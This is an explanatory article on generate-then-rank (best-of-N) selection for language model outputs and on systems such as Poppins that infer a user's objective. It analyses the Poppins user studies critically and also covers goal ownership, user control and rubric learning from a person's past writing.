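# Generate-then-rank: steering language model outputs toward a single inferred objective

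## How generate-then-rank works

A language model writes text piece by piece and usually picks each piece partly at random, so it tends to give different answers to the same request. A generate-then-rank system collects several answers to one request, scores each of them, and shows the user the one with the highest score. The method doesn't require retraining the model, and it suits almost anything a language model can write, such as a reply to a question, comments on an essay, or the design of a small piece of software.

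### The parts

The *generator* is the language model call that produces the answers, and the *candidate pool* is the set of answers it produces for one request. The *ranker* scores or compares the candidates. It can be a reward model, which developers train on human or machine preferences to score any response, or a language-model judge, which is a general language model prompted to score or compare candidates. For computer code, the ranker can be a suite of tests. Many papers call the ranker an "evaluator" or "verifier". The *objective* is the statement or function that defines what makes one candidate better than another.

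*Just-In-Time Objectives* (Lam, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge that is about as simple as possible. The prompt contains a goal, a candidate, and an instruction to rate how relevant and helpful the candidate is for that goal, replying only with a number between 0 and 1. That number is a *proxy score*, which stands in for *true quality*, or how good the candidate is by the standard the ranker is meant to represent (here, whether the candidate would really help this person with this goal). Many of the problems with these systems start when the proxy score and true quality differ.

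The last step is to apply a selection rule. The usual rule, as Landesberg (2026) defines it in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, picks the candidate with the highest score and breaks ties at random. Random tie-breaking can miss a much better candidate. Landesberg gives an example with four candidates whose true quality is 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives all four the same score, the system picks at random, and the expected quality is about 0.74, even though the best candidate's is 0.90.

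Some systems relax the rule of taking the top-scoring candidate and offer a short list. In Poppins, the tool-building system of Lam and colleagues, the top candidate is used by default, but users can open the other options and pick one that scored lower. Another variant sets a threshold and keeps generating until a candidate meets it. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) calls this rewind-and-repeat. If one in five candidates meets the threshold, the system needs five on average, but a single run may take one or twenty. Someone also has to choose a sensible threshold before any candidates exist. Taking the highest score avoids both problems because the number of candidates is fixed and only their order matters, so doubling every score wouldn't change which one is chosen.

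Generate-then-rank is much older than chatbots. Speech recognisers of the 1990s commonly produced a list of the most likely transcriptions of a recording, called an "N-best list", and a second, slower model rescored it. Statistical translation systems of the 2000s did the same with candidate translations. They used two stages largely because a model that examines whole sentences is too slow to run on every possible sentence but can score a few hundred. The lists came from a search for the most probable outputs, so neighbouring entries often differed by only a word or two, whereas random sampling from a language model can produce quite different drafts. These systems also had the same objective for every user, which was to match what the speaker said or come close to a reference translation.

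### Best-of-N

The standard version goes by the name *best-of-N*: generate N candidates and return the one with the highest score. In symbols,

y₁, …, y_N ∼ π(· | x)

ŷ = the candidate y_i with the largest r(x, y_i)

x is the request, together with any context the system adds to it. The generator, π(· | x), is a probability distribution over all the texts the model might write in reply, and ∼ means that each candidate is a separate random draw from it. N is the number of candidates. The ranker, r, gives candidate y_i the score r(x, y_i), and ŷ is the text the user sees. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in their survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a reward model usually serves as a training target, whereas best-of-N uses it only after generation, to rerank the candidates. The method can therefore be used with almost any generator.

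It is useful to know what this does to the odds of a given text reaching the user. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) has the formula. Provided that no two texts tie, best-of-N returns a text y with probability (strictly, probability density)

N × Q(y)^(N−1) × π(y | x)

where Q(y) is the share of the generator's output that scores no higher than y. The last factor is the generator's own probability of writing y, and the rest is a weight that depends on y's place in the ranker's order. With N = 4, a text at the very top of the order becomes four times as likely as before. A text in the middle becomes half as likely, and one that outscores only a quarter of the generator's output becomes a sixteenth as likely.

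The weight never exceeds N, so ranking can make a text at most N times as likely as it was under the generator. With four candidates, a text that the generator would write once in ten thousand tries reaches the user at most about four times in ten thousand, however highly the ranker scores it. A text that the generator would never write still has probability zero after ranking.

### Two places for the objective

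An objective can go into the generator's prompt, the ranker's prompt, or both. Lam and colleagues add the same short description to the instructions for writing candidates and for scoring them. The description therefore affects both which candidates the generator writes and which of those the user sees after ranking.

Ranking alone can already change the result completely. Suppose a researcher asks for feedback on a paper draft and the generator produces four comments. A judge then scores each comment under two different objectives (the numbers are invented):

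| Comment | "Clarify the contribution" | "Answer the reviewer on sampling" |
|---|---|---|
| A. State the main finding in the first sentence of the abstract | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| B. Say in the introduction which groups the finding covers | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| C. Explain in the methods section how you chose the participants | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| D. Break up the long sentences | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The researcher sees comment A when the objective is "clarify the contribution" and comment C when it is "answer the reviewer on sampling". The generator produced the same pool of comments in both cases.

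The table also shows that the ranker can do no better than the best comment in the pool, which here scores 0.8. The language model might be able to write a comment that names the exact extra analysis the reviewer would accept and scores 0.95, but the ranker can't choose it because it isn't in this pool. The result therefore depends on *pool coverage*, the chance that the pool contains at least one good candidate. If each of N drafts independently has probability p of being good, coverage is 1 − (1 − p)^N. A generator that writes a good comment 1% of the time has 4% coverage with four drafts and 63% with a hundred. If putting the objective into the generator's prompt raises p from 1% to 20%, four drafts give 59% coverage, nearly as much as a hundred drafts gave before.

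*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) makes the same point more generally. When the generator puts much less probability on high-quality outputs than a better model would, N must be very large to match that model. Steering the generator is therefore more efficient when good candidates are rare, while a ranker is useful when they are fairly common but mixed with worse ones.

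The two can also interfere with each other. Landesberg notes that best-of-N is less useful when the candidates are nearly identical. A prompt that restricts the generator to one narrow aim may improve the average draft but make the drafts more alike, which leaves less to gain from ranking them.

### How much ranking can add

In the ideal case, the drafts are independent, no two tie, and the ranker always puts them in their true order. A single random draft is then better, on average, than 50% of the generator's output for the same request. The best of N drafts is better, on average, than a fraction N/(N+1) of that output.

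Beirami and colleagues give an intuitive explanation of N/(N+1) that needs no calculus. Suppose we draw N + 1 drafts, give N to the ranker, and keep the last as the unranked reply. Each draft is equally likely to be the best, so the ranker's N drafts include the best one N times out of N + 1. N/(N+1) is therefore also a *win rate*, the share of paired comparisons in which one system's output beats the other's. This agrees with reading N/(N+1) as a position, because a text at position 80% beats a fresh draft 80% of the time.

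| Candidates (N) | Average position of the winner |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 67% |
| 4 | 80% |
| 10 | 91% |
| 100 | 99% |

The first few drafts provide most of the gain. Going from one draft to four adds 30 points, while going from 10 to 100 adds 8 and takes ten times as much compute for generation. A text's position only shows how it compares with other texts from the same generator, so if everything the generator writes about a topic is poor, the text at 99% is also poor.

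Actual systems fall short of the ideal case in several ways, and the effect of ties is the easiest to calculate. Beirami and colleagues consider a generator that produces only two outputs, equally often, one better than the other. Ranking a large pool almost always selects the better output, but a single unranked draft is that same output half the time, and a tie counts as half a win. The win rate therefore levels off at 75% as N grows. With four drafts it is 72%, compared with 80% in the ideal case. Ties are also common for questions with one obvious answer, such as the capital of France, so ranking improves those answers little.

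Candidates can lose their independence when the system requests them together. The prompts that Lam and colleagues publish for Poppins ask for several tool ideas in a single call, so the model writes the second idea with the first already in its context. This could help the model avoid repeating itself, but it could also carry one misreading of the task through the whole list. N/(N+1) does not strictly apply to a pool generated this way.

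The least realistic assumption is that the ranker is perfect. In a pool of two drafts, the better one sits at position 67% on average and the worse one at 33%. If a ranker picks the better draft 70% of the time, and its mistakes don't depend on how far apart the drafts are, the winner's average position is 0.7 × 67 + 0.3 × 33, or about 57%. Choosing at random would average 50%, so this ranker gains about 7 points, less than half of the 17 a perfect ranker would gain.

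Generating more candidates does not necessarily fix this. Liu and colleagues warn that a larger pool can make it easier to find outputs that exploit the ranker's errors, which in the worst case leads to overoptimization, where outputs with higher proxy scores have lower true quality. Sriraman and Block prove that best-of-N with a tuned N achieves the best win rate that sampling and scoring allow, if the ranker seldom disagrees with the true order on pairs of typical outputs. They also find that a pool can be too large.

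### One objective, inferred

So far, this section has taken the objective as given. In practice, developers often set one objective for everybody, and it blends many aims. A general reward model, for example, combines helpfulness, accuracy, tone and much else into one number. A *single* objective has only one aim, such as answering the reviewer on sampling. An *induced* objective is one that nobody wrote down for the system, which infers it from evidence about the user or users (a screen, a history, a conversation, reactions to earlier outputs). An objective can have either property without the other. A researcher who types "judge these only by whether they answer the reviewer" has supplied a single objective, but the system has not inferred it.

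Lam and colleagues use the term *just-in-time objective* for an induced objective for what one user is doing now. The system stores it as a name, a description of one or two sentences, and a weight from 1 to 10 for its estimated importance. They distinguish it from the user's *goal*, which is the person's own intention over some period of time. The objective is the system's working version of that goal, in a form that a generator and a ranker can use, and it may represent the goal badly.

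Lam and colleagues argue for steering a model towards a single objective because its default output is generic. While writing their paper, they asked a language model about their introduction. It suggested replacing technical phrases, breaking up sentences and moving details to a later section. They found this useful but bland, and thought a seasoned researcher would have commented on the core argument. They attribute the blandness to how models are trained. Developers must fix a model's training objectives long before anyone brings it a particular task, so they have to guess what people will need and tune the model for many things together, including reasoning, values and the preferences of people who disagree with one another. Lam and colleagues argue that optimising for all of these jointly pushes the model towards safe output, "like a design by committee". Users could override the default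 with a detailed request but rarely do, partly because they find it hard to put what they want into a prompt.

A person may have many aims for their writing in general, but what they want from one paragraph in the next few minutes may be simple enough to state as a single objective in one sentence. Lam and colleagues compare this to calculus, where a short enough piece of a curve looks like a straight line.

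The weakest part of the argument is the claim that joint training leads to bland output, which the paper supports with citations but does not test separately. The table of four comments shows that blending objectives can produce a compromise, but whether it does depends on the method. If the two columns are averaged, comment C, a specialised piece of advice, wins with 0.60. If each comment is scored by the lower of its two numbers, comment B wins with 0.5, although it is nobody's first choice. The output may also be bland simply because the request is vague. A human reader asked to "give feedback on this draft" with no further information might well start with the long sentences too. Adding a specific objective should help under either explanation, so evidence that it helps does not show which one is right.

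For someone building such a system, it matters more how often the system infers the right objective. If the researcher in the earlier example needs an answer to the reviewer, inferring that objective gets them comment C, worth 0.8 to them, while inferring "clarify the contribution" gets them comment A, worth 0.2. A comment picked at random would be worth 0.45 on average. If these are the only two objectives the system might infer, it has to infer the right one more than about 42% of the time for its ranking to beat a random pick. Showing a short list makes a wrong inference less harmful, since the researcher can still find comment C further down. This is less likely to help if the wrong objective also went into the generator's prompt, because the model may never have written comment C.

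## What the Poppins studies measured

Poppins infers an objective from a screenshot of what a user is working on. It then generates and ranks either experts, in whose voice a language model gives advice, or designs for software tools, and it writes the code for the chosen design. Lam and colleagues evaluated it in three studies. In two online experiments, people rated inferred goals and compared outputs in pairs. In the third, people used the system in a lab on their own writing. The results favour the approach, although the largest effects come from the smallest sample, and the results depend a lot on which part of the system each comparison tested.

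### The two online experiments

Study 1 had 14 participants, who submitted records of their browsing over three days. It covered 70 screen contexts, which the researchers filtered for suitability. Study 2 had 205 participants from Prolific, a platform for paid online studies. Each uploaded two screenshots of moments when AI help might be useful, for a total of 410. Their tasks included travel plans, spreadsheets, code, CVs and short stories.

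Participants rated how accurate and how useful an inferred goal was for their task, on a scale from −3 to +3 where +2 meant "accurate" or "useful". They also saw pairs of outputs in random order and picked the more helpful output in each pair. One output came from a model with the objective in its instructions, and the other came from the same model without it. The pairs covered experts to consult, designs for a tool, and feedback on the task.

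| | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy of the objective | 2.04 | 1.92 |
| Average usefulness of the objective | 2.18 | 2.06 |
| Win rate, experts | 85.7% | 70.5% |
| Win rate, tool designs | 73.2% | 66.3% |
| Win rate, feedback | 71.4% | 66.1% |

Study 2 deserves more weight because it is far larger. Study 1 had only 14 participants, and its percentages fit a total of 56 judged contexts (four per person) better than 70. A sample that small leaves a lot of room for chance. Every win rate was lower in Study 2, even though its participants had more say over the objective.

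A 66% win rate is still a real improvement, about as often as the better of two drafts, chosen by a perfect ranker, would beat a third. Participants still chose the output made without the objective about a third of the time. Because they had to pick one output from each pair, a slight preference counted as much as a strong one, so the win rates measure how often the objective helped but not how much.

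People chose between descriptions of experts and tools, and nobody in these two experiments used a working tool. Feedback was the only one of the three they could judge in its finished form, and it had the lowest win rate in both experiments. Lam and colleagues also found feedback the most variable. Neither the type of task nor its subject predicted when people preferred the version with the objective.

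The pattern was clearer for tool designs. People in the early stages of a project, or with a simple practical task, often preferred the baseline's design. A fiction writer, for example, might want a "character voice generator", which produces something to use straight away. With an objective, the model tended to propose something like a "character development framework", which has the writer step back and plan. The preference for simple tools was strongest when people were brainstorming or trying to understand a text. One possible reason is that the judge is prompted to rate only how relevant and helpful a design is for the goal, not how much work the tool would take to use, so ambitious tools aren't scored lower for being tiring.

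### What the accuracy ratings leave open

An average near 2 means that the typical inferred goal seemed accurate to the person whose screen it came from. However, neither experiment included a baseline, such as ratings of a goal inferred from someone else's screen or of a stock goal that would suit almost any document. One of the paper's example objectives, "Enhance technical clarity", would fit almost any technical draft. A system could earn good accuracy ratings with goals like that while using very little information about the individual.

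Some of the advantage in win rates may also come from extra thinking about the task rather than from the match to one person's aim. The model that infers the goals first considers the document's genre, how finished it is, who will read it, and what an ideal version would contain. The baseline model gets no such analysis. Giving the generator an objective inferred from a different person doing similar work would help separate the two effects.

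Evidence from a related system suggests that accuracy alone is a limited measure, because an inferred goal can describe someone's activity correctly and still miss what they care about. *What Are You Really Trying to Do?* (Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) describes Tempo, which shares two authors with Poppins. Tempo infers a person's long-term goals from a week of screenshots and a short self-description, and lets the person edit them. When the researchers removed the self-description, the share of goals that the 14 participants rated as accurate hardly changed (80% with it, 79% without). The share rated as reflecting the person's priorities, and not merely what they happened to do, fell from 87% to 73%.

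Tempo's goals averaged 1.25 for accuracy, compared with about 2 for the short-term goals in Poppins. This fits Lam and colleagues' claim that aims are easier to infer over short periods, but the support is weak because the studies used different raters and different goals.

### Who chose the goal

Study 2 also differed from the automatic system in that participants chose a goal before the system generated any outputs. They saw the three inferred goals with the highest weights, in random order, and could pick one or write their own. The system then generated experts, tool designs and feedback for the chosen goal.

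| Goal the participant called most important | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Inferred goal with the highest weight | 42.9% |
| Inferred goal with the second-highest weight | 29.5% |
| Inferred goal with the third-highest weight | 25.4% |
| The participant's own | 2.2% |

When run automatically, Poppins uses the goal with the highest weight. In Study 2, participants replaced that goal in 57.1% of cases. They kept it in the other 42.9%, compared with about a third expected from a random pick among the three goals, so the weights carry some information, but not much. The Study 2 win rates therefore measure a system in which a person corrected the objective more often than not. The automatic pipeline might do worse, but the Study 2 results don't measure by how much. Study 1 comes closer to testing it because participants didn't choose the goal first, but the study was small and used only contexts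 that had passed the filter.

Participants rated the top goal "accurate" or better in 76.6% of cases but chose a different one in 57.1%, so in at least a third of cases they rated the top goal accurate and still preferred another. People often have several real aims at once. Someone revising a CV may want to shorten it, fix the layout and adapt it to a particular job, and would welcome help with any of these. The system has difficulty telling which aim comes first, and some systems avoid the choice by hedging across several goals.

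Lam and colleagues stress that participants chose an inferred goal over one of their own in 97.8% of cases. That is encouraging, but choosing a goal takes less effort than writing one, and participants had already seen three inferred goals when they made the choice. We can conclude that the lists nearly always contained an acceptable goal. To find out whether they contained what people would have written without suggestions, researchers would need a different experiment, such as one where they ask participants for a goal before showing them the list.

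### How much the ranker added

The win rates so far measure the effect of putting the objective in the generator's prompt. To test the objective in the ranker, Lam and colleagues generated pools of 1, 10 and 100 pieces of feedback, all with the objective in the prompt. The judge picked the best candidate from each pool, and participants compared the three winners in pairs. Since every candidate came from the same steered generator, a preference for winners from larger pools should reflect the judge's choices.

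The larger pool won 61.9% of comparisons in Study 1 and 59.2% in Study 2. The winner from the pool of 100 beat its two rivals 75.0% of the time in Study 1 and 57.6% in Study 2.

We can use these figures to calculate how often best-of-10 beat best-of-1, which Lam and colleagues do not highlight. Each context has three comparisons, and two of them involve the pool of 100, so subtracting those two from the total leaves best-of-10 against best-of-1. For Study 2, this gives 3 × 59.2 − 2 × 57.6, or about 62%. For Study 1, the same calculation gives about 36%, so a single unranked piece of feedback beat the best of ten more often than not.

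Study 1's percentages fit a single context per person, which would make the 36% 5 wins out of 14, too few to mean much. The overall 61.9% would be 26 wins out of 42, and a fair coin does at least that well about 8% of the time. Study 1 is therefore too small to show whether the ranker works. In Study 2, where 205 people each made at least three comparisons, 59% is too far from 50% to be luck.

For comparison with the 59% figure, a perfect ranker's best of 10 drafts would beat a single draft 10 times in 11, or about 91% of the time. Its best of 100 would beat its best of 10 at the same rate, because the best of all 110 drafts would be in the larger pool 100 times out of 110.

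| Comparison | Ideal ranker | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-10 beats best-of-1 | 91% | about 62% |
| Best-of-100 beats best-of-10 | 91% | about 54% |
| Larger pool wins, all three comparisons | 94% | 59% |

The ranker helps, but it gains only about a fifth of what an ideal ranker would. The judge's errors don't account for all of the shortfall, because two pieces of feedback are sometimes equally good, and the participant's choice between them is then close to random.

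Most of the gain comes from the first ten candidates. In Study 2, going from 10 to 100 improved the win rate by only 3.5%. Lam and colleagues suggest that quality may already reach its maximum in a small pool, or that the generator may produce too little variety, in which case making the candidates differ more would help.

In both explanations, the problem is the pool. The judge could also be responsible, if the pool of 100 contains better feedback that the judge can't identify, perhaps because many candidates get the same score. The published comparisons don't distinguish these cases, because participants only saw the winners. If participants had also rated a few random candidates from each pool, their ratings would show whether there was anything better to find. That would help determine whether to improve the judge or make the pool more varied, since improving one won't help if the problem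 is the other.

The test also covers only feedback, whereas Poppins uses ranking to choose experts and tool designs. The paper's worked example has three of each. Nobody has measured what ranking adds when there are three tool designs to choose from, which is closer to what a Poppins user gets.

### A generic judge

Participants may have preferred the larger pools simply because the judge picked well-written feedback, which any competent judge would do. In that case the user's objective would add nothing to the ranking step. Lam and colleagues later measured agreement between their judge and a generic one using kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.34 overall and 0.46 in the cases where users had preferred the larger pool.

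If two judges each chose between two options and picked each option half the time, a kappa of 0.34 would mean that they agreed on 67% of choices, and a kappa of 0.46 would mean that they agreed on 73%. The objective clearly changes what the judge selects.

But the judges' disagreement counts in favour of the objective only if users prefer the objective-aware judge's picks when the two differ. A judge that scored at random would disagree with the generic judge even more, with a kappa near 0, and would be useless. The higher agreement in the cases that users liked is, if anything, a reason for doubt, because it suggests that a generic judge would have made many of the same successful picks. A direct test would give both judges the same pool and let the user choose between their winners. Until someone runs it, we have reasonable evidence that ranking helps somewhat, and very little that the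 inferred objective is the reason.

### Seventeen people and their own writing

For the lab study, Lam and colleagues invited 17 university students who regularly used language models to one-hour sessions. The students brought their own writing, including a scholarship essay, a science fiction story and a manga translation. Each student first used two tools in random order: a plain chat tool and Poppins-experts, the version of Poppins that generates experts and presents their advice in a ready-made layout. Everyone then tried Poppins-tools, which writes new software for the task.

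Participants rated the overall quality of Poppins above that of the chat tool, and the paper's abstract calls the difference significant. The comparison was exploratory. Its test statistic, z = −1.75, gives a p-value of 0.04 in a one-sided test, which considers only whether Poppins is better. The more usual two-sided test, which allows for a difference in either direction, gives 0.08, above the conventional limit of 0.05. With 17 participants, the result is promising but not firm.

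The sessions compared two whole products, so even a firm result would not show that the objective was responsible. Poppins-experts also had a tutorial, background material from a web search, several named experts and a layout designed for feedback, while the chat tool had only a text box and a reply.

Sixteen of the 17 participants rated the inferred goal "relevant" or "very relevant" with Poppins-experts, and 14 did with Poppins-tools. Several liked not having to write a prompt. One said they could think about what kind of feedback they wanted instead of how to word the request.

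Inferring a good goal did not guarantee a useful tool, however. Fifteen participants found the proposed tool design relevant, but the group found Poppins-tools substantially less useful than Poppins-experts. Lam and colleagues suspect the reason was the quality of the generated interfaces, some of which had buttons that did nothing. Ranking the tool designs can't account for whether the finished tool works, because the judge scores these written descriptions before any code exists. A model later criticises and repairs the code, but it works on a single version rather than choosing between several. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, wrote the code, so newer models may already have reduced this problem.

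Eleven participants preferred Poppins-experts and six preferred Poppins-tools. Many of the eleven wanted comments on their text and had no use for an interactive tool, however well it fitted their goal. A ranker can't help here, because the developer had already decided that every candidate would be a tool. Some of the six were delighted. One student got a "Technical Protocol Generator" for writing detailed experimental procedures and said they would never have thought of asking for one.

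The split is also relevant to a wider argument about software made on the spot. In *The Interface of Theseus*, Bernstein (2026), the last-named author of the Poppins paper, concedes much of the case against such software. He recalls that Microsoft withdrew menus that rearranged themselves because users found them unpredictable, and he accepts that people can't grow familiar with an interface they use once and throw away. But he argues that people put up with awkward software if it is useful enough, as they did with the file-sharing program Napster, and that temporary tools can combine information from many applications.

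That may turn out to be right, but the lab sessions give it little support so far, since most participants preferred the version with fixed layouts. The sessions were also too short to test the objection about familiarity, because people who see each interface for ten minutes don't have time to form habits. To test it, we would need to follow people for weeks as they do the same kind of work with a different tool each time.

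### Accepting a suggested goal

During the sessions, Lam and colleagues noticed that participants quickly confirmed the inferred goals unless a goal was obviously wrong. They worry that people may accept a suggestion instead of thinking about what they want. Language models may also favour certain kinds of goal. Users could drift towards problems a model can easily help with, or towards goals with a visible product, and away from private reflection.

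One participant had no goals at first, then recognised the ones Poppins offered as "something that I need, but I just didn't know until I saw it". Poppins may have put into words an aim this person already had, or it may have given them a new one that sounded sensible. We can't tell which from a rating collected after someone has seen the goal, because we would expect high accuracy ratings in either case.

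Lam and colleagues reply that every model already steers its users towards some objective, which is normally hidden and may be biased. Poppins exposes this problem by showing the objective, and it lets people override that objective. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks an ordinary chatbot is neutral, but it is less convincing as a reassurance about Poppins, because an override helps only if people use it, and the researchers observed that they tend not to. An inferred goal may also be more persuasive than a hidden default, because it is a claim about what the user is trying to do rather than a suggestion about the text, such as using shorter sentences.

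The team suggests pausing the system now and then so users can type in their own goals, or asking them for broader goals to guide the inferred ones. It did not test either idea.

As of October 2026, no independent group appears to have repeated the Poppins studies. *Goals as First-Class Abstractions in Human-AI Collaboration* (Tankelevitch and Rintel, 2026) separately argues that AI systems should represent goals explicitly, because goals in office work often go unstated or get confused with outputs. This supports the general idea of a visible objective, but not having software write it.

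Chi, Rietsche and colleagues (2026) ran the most relevant independent experiment on that point, reported in *Optimized but Unowned*. They asked 470 adults to write a reflection on the past year. Half then wrote three personal goals for themselves. The others had to retype, word for word, three goals that a language model had written from their reflection. Two weeks later, they asked the 332 people who returned whether they had acted on their goals.

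| | Own goals | Model's goals |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of wording (1 to 5, rated by a model) | 3.70 | 4.69 |
| "Reflects what I truly want" (1 to 7) | 6.30 | 4.92 |
| Sense of ownership (1 to 7) | 6.22 | 4.19 |
| Acted on at least two goals | 72.8% | 46.6% |

The model's goals were more specific and easier to measure, and human raters agreed that they were better written, but people cared about them less and acted on them less. A ranker that scored goals for their wording would have picked the wrong ones, which is another example of the gap between proxy score and true quality. The experiment also compared the model's goals with people's own, which the Poppins studies did not do. People gave their own goals 6.30 out of 7, and without that figure the model's 4.92 would look respectable.

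These results can't be applied directly to Poppins. Chi and colleagues assigned the goals, and participants couldn't reject or edit them. Having to copy out goals that someone else had written for their lives may have irritated participants enough to lower the ratings by itself. Personal goals also depend on the person's effort over weeks, while a Poppins goal lasts for minutes and the software does much of the work. If someone wants a clearer abstract, it may not matter much who phrased the request.

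These results matter more when the user has to do the remaining work. Feedback on an argument does little good if the writer doesn't care enough to rebuild it. Chi and colleagues found that the loss of ownership was about 55% larger among people with low general confidence in their own abilities than among those with high confidence. Poppins should be most helpful to people who struggle to say what they want, and some of them may be in the less confident group. *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots* (2026) similarly reports lower commitment and a weaker intention to act among people who used more elaborate versions of goal-setting chatbots.

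People don't accept everything passively, though. *Intent Lenses* (2026) describes a system that guesses why someone photographed something, such as a research poster, and organises the notes accordingly. For the seven most common types of purpose, it inferred about 13 purposes per participant. On average, participants made fewer than three edits, deleted about two purposes and added about four of their own. A low rate of correction may therefore mean that the suggestions were good enough to keep, and does not prove that people have stopped thinking. It would help if researchers reported what users add as well as what they correct.

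### Control in principle and in practice

Poppins users can select a different objective, rewrite it, add one or delete it, and they can do the same with experts and tool designs. With Poppins-experts, 12 of the 17 lab participants said they had sufficient or very sufficient control. Yet some people who wanted to change a tool did not do it. Lam and colleagues describe this as a difference between control in principle and control in practice.

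The number of options may be part of the reason. A first-time user faces several objectives, experts and designs, each with its own fields to edit, which Lam and colleagues acknowledge could be overwhelming. The system also needs one to three minutes to infer an objective and apply it. When a tool is nearly right, living with its faults can be easier than finding which earlier choices caused them. The researchers propose simpler versions in which users edit only the objective, or choose from interfaces that someone has already checked.

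Simpler controls wouldn't settle how much control the user has. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) points out that people may keep the final choice over whether to use something an AI made without controlling the action it carries out. A Poppins user can close a bad tool, but closing it doesn't get them the tool they wanted. Sapkota and colleagues make a related argument that the same search for a new home could come from a wish to give a family stability or to leave a community where the person no longer belongs. More screenshots may never settle which it is, and a system that decides alone has to "pick one plausible interpretation and impose that choice on the user". In Tempo, users can trace an inferred goal back to the activities behind it and correct the mistake where it arose, and the system must respect the correction in later rounds. A Poppins user who rewrites a wrong objective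 fixes the current tool, but the next screenshot may lead to the same mistake.

Responsibility for a generated tool is also hard to assign. To get the protocol generator, a student showed the system a piece of writing. One model inferred the goal and proposed the tool, a second scored the proposal, and a third wrote the code. If the tool leaves a safety step out of a laboratory procedure, the error is in something the student didn't design and the developer never saw. The published instructions for the code-checking step cover things like loading indicators, layout and working buttons, but not whether the tool's content is correct.

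Lam and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear who should be accountable. They call for developers to limit what these systems can do and to monitor the objectives and outputs that users produce. But to catch dangerous tools this way, developers would have to look at some information that users would prefer to keep private, because an objective inferred from someone's screen can reveal what they are working on. Lam and colleagues separately warn about exposing that kind of information.

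Some participants also objected that Poppins can generate advice in the voice of a real researcher, based on material from the web. One complained that "you're assigning the quote to an expert when the expert never said this". Lam and colleagues respond by labelling these outputs as the model's and showing the background material. That helps a careful reader, but the invented quotation still has a real person's name on it, and that person has no way to see or correct it.

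## Objectives inferred from histories and conversation

Poppins infers an objective from one screenshot. A screenshot shows what someone is doing now, but not whether they do it every week or gave up on it yesterday. A longer record can help, such as several days of computer use, ten reviews the person has written, or a conversation in which they explain what they want. The system then has to decide what to keep from the record, how far to trust it, and what to do when it suggests several goals.

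### Turning a record into statements

A week of screenshots is too long to put in a ranker's prompt, so the system has to condense it first. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) does this with a *general user model*, a collection of short statements about a person, called propositions. If a friend's wedding invitation appears on screen, a language model might write "User is invited to friend's wedding" with a confidence of 1.0, and guess with a confidence of 0.4 that the user needs to buy or rent a suit. Each proposition links to the observations behind it and has a decay score for how quickly it goes out of date.

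When a new observation arrives, the model writes new propositions, searches the collection for similar ones, and rewrites the related ones together. In one example, an old proposition was that the user looks at ice cream recipes while writing, and a new one was that the user had sent such recipes to a colleague during a meeting. Each had a confidence of 6 out of 10. The model merged them into "User is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes" and raised the confidence to 10, the highest possible score, even though the merged claim is broader than either original. The model writes the new number as part of its reply, with no rule of probability connecting it to the two sixes, so only an experiment can show whether such numbers are meaningful.

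Propositions can be about anything, whereas a ranker needs criteria that a draft can meet or fail. Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation*, induce criteria of this kind, called rubrics, from a person's own writing. In their method, PARL, a model reads up to ten of the person's latest texts and proposes criteria, each about a single feature. A judge then checks every criterion against every text. PARL keeps criterion r only if

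(1/n) × Σ 1(yᵢ satisfies r) ≥ τ

Here y₁, …, yₙ are the past texts, 1(…) equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false, and τ is a threshold. The left side is the share of past texts that satisfy the criterion. Qiu and colleagues recommend a high threshold, such as 1.0, which requires every past text to satisfy the criterion. A new draft's score is the share of the remaining criteria that it meets.

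Take someone who has written five film reviews (an invented example):

| Criterion | Reviews that satisfy it | Kept at τ = 0.8 | Kept at τ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a verdict in the first sentence | 5 of 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Compares the film with the director's earlier work | 4 of 5 | Yes | No |
| Mentions the price of the disc | 2 of 5 | No | No |

If a new draft opens with a verdict but makes no comparison, it scores 0.5 at the lower threshold and 1.0 at the higher one. The judge's mistakes also matter more at the higher threshold. If the judge wrongly fails a text 5% of the time, a criterion that truly fits all ten of a person's texts passes only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰).

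A criterion can pass the threshold without being personal, as "uses complete sentences" would for almost everyone. Qiu and colleagues therefore train the model that writes the criteria, rewarding it when the person's own next text scores higher than imitations by other models. They also trained a version whose reward depended only on how well the person's own text scored. On Amazon reviews, its criteria were so lenient that every text passed, including texts from a model given no information about the person.

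With the full training, the share of texts that met all of a person's criteria was:

| | Amazon reviews | Reddit posts | News headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's own text | 93.1% | 84.8% | 83.2% |
| The best imitation | 90.5% | 77.0% | 81.4% |
| A model with no history | 27.2% | 21.9% | 33.1% |

The criteria clearly separate a person's writing from generic output. They separate it much less well from a good imitation, though this may be partly because the imitation is close. Training used some of the same imitation methods as the test, but on the reviews, the person's text also ranked above the output of several methods not used in training.

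Having more past texts helps distinguish a person's own reviews from imitations. With no past texts, the best imitation passed more often than the person's own reviews by 1.8 percentage points, and with two it still led by 0.7 points. The person's own reviews led by 0.2 points with five past texts and by 2.6 with ten. One likely reason is that a longer history rules out coincidences. If half of all reviews have some feature, two reviews by the same person will both have it by chance a quarter of the time, but ten will all have it only about once in a thousand times.

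These experiments test whether the criteria can be used to identify an author, but not whether a user would prefer the highest-scoring draft. For example, someone who wants feedback on a rambling introduction doesn't want rambling comments. Criteria from a person's past texts therefore seem better suited to judging drafts they will send under their own name than to choosing advice for them.

### How sure the system should be

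To test the general user model, Shaikh and colleagues asked 18 people to export their last 200 emails. The system built a model of each person from these emails, and participants judged about 76% of the propositions they were shown, ten each, to be correct. Two simpler versions, one without the search for related propositions and one without search or revision, did almost as well, at 73% and 74%. But a statement about someone can easily be true and still dull, and the full system had a clearer lead when participants ranked the outputs against each other. It won 62% of its comparisons, while the simpler versions won 46% and 42%.

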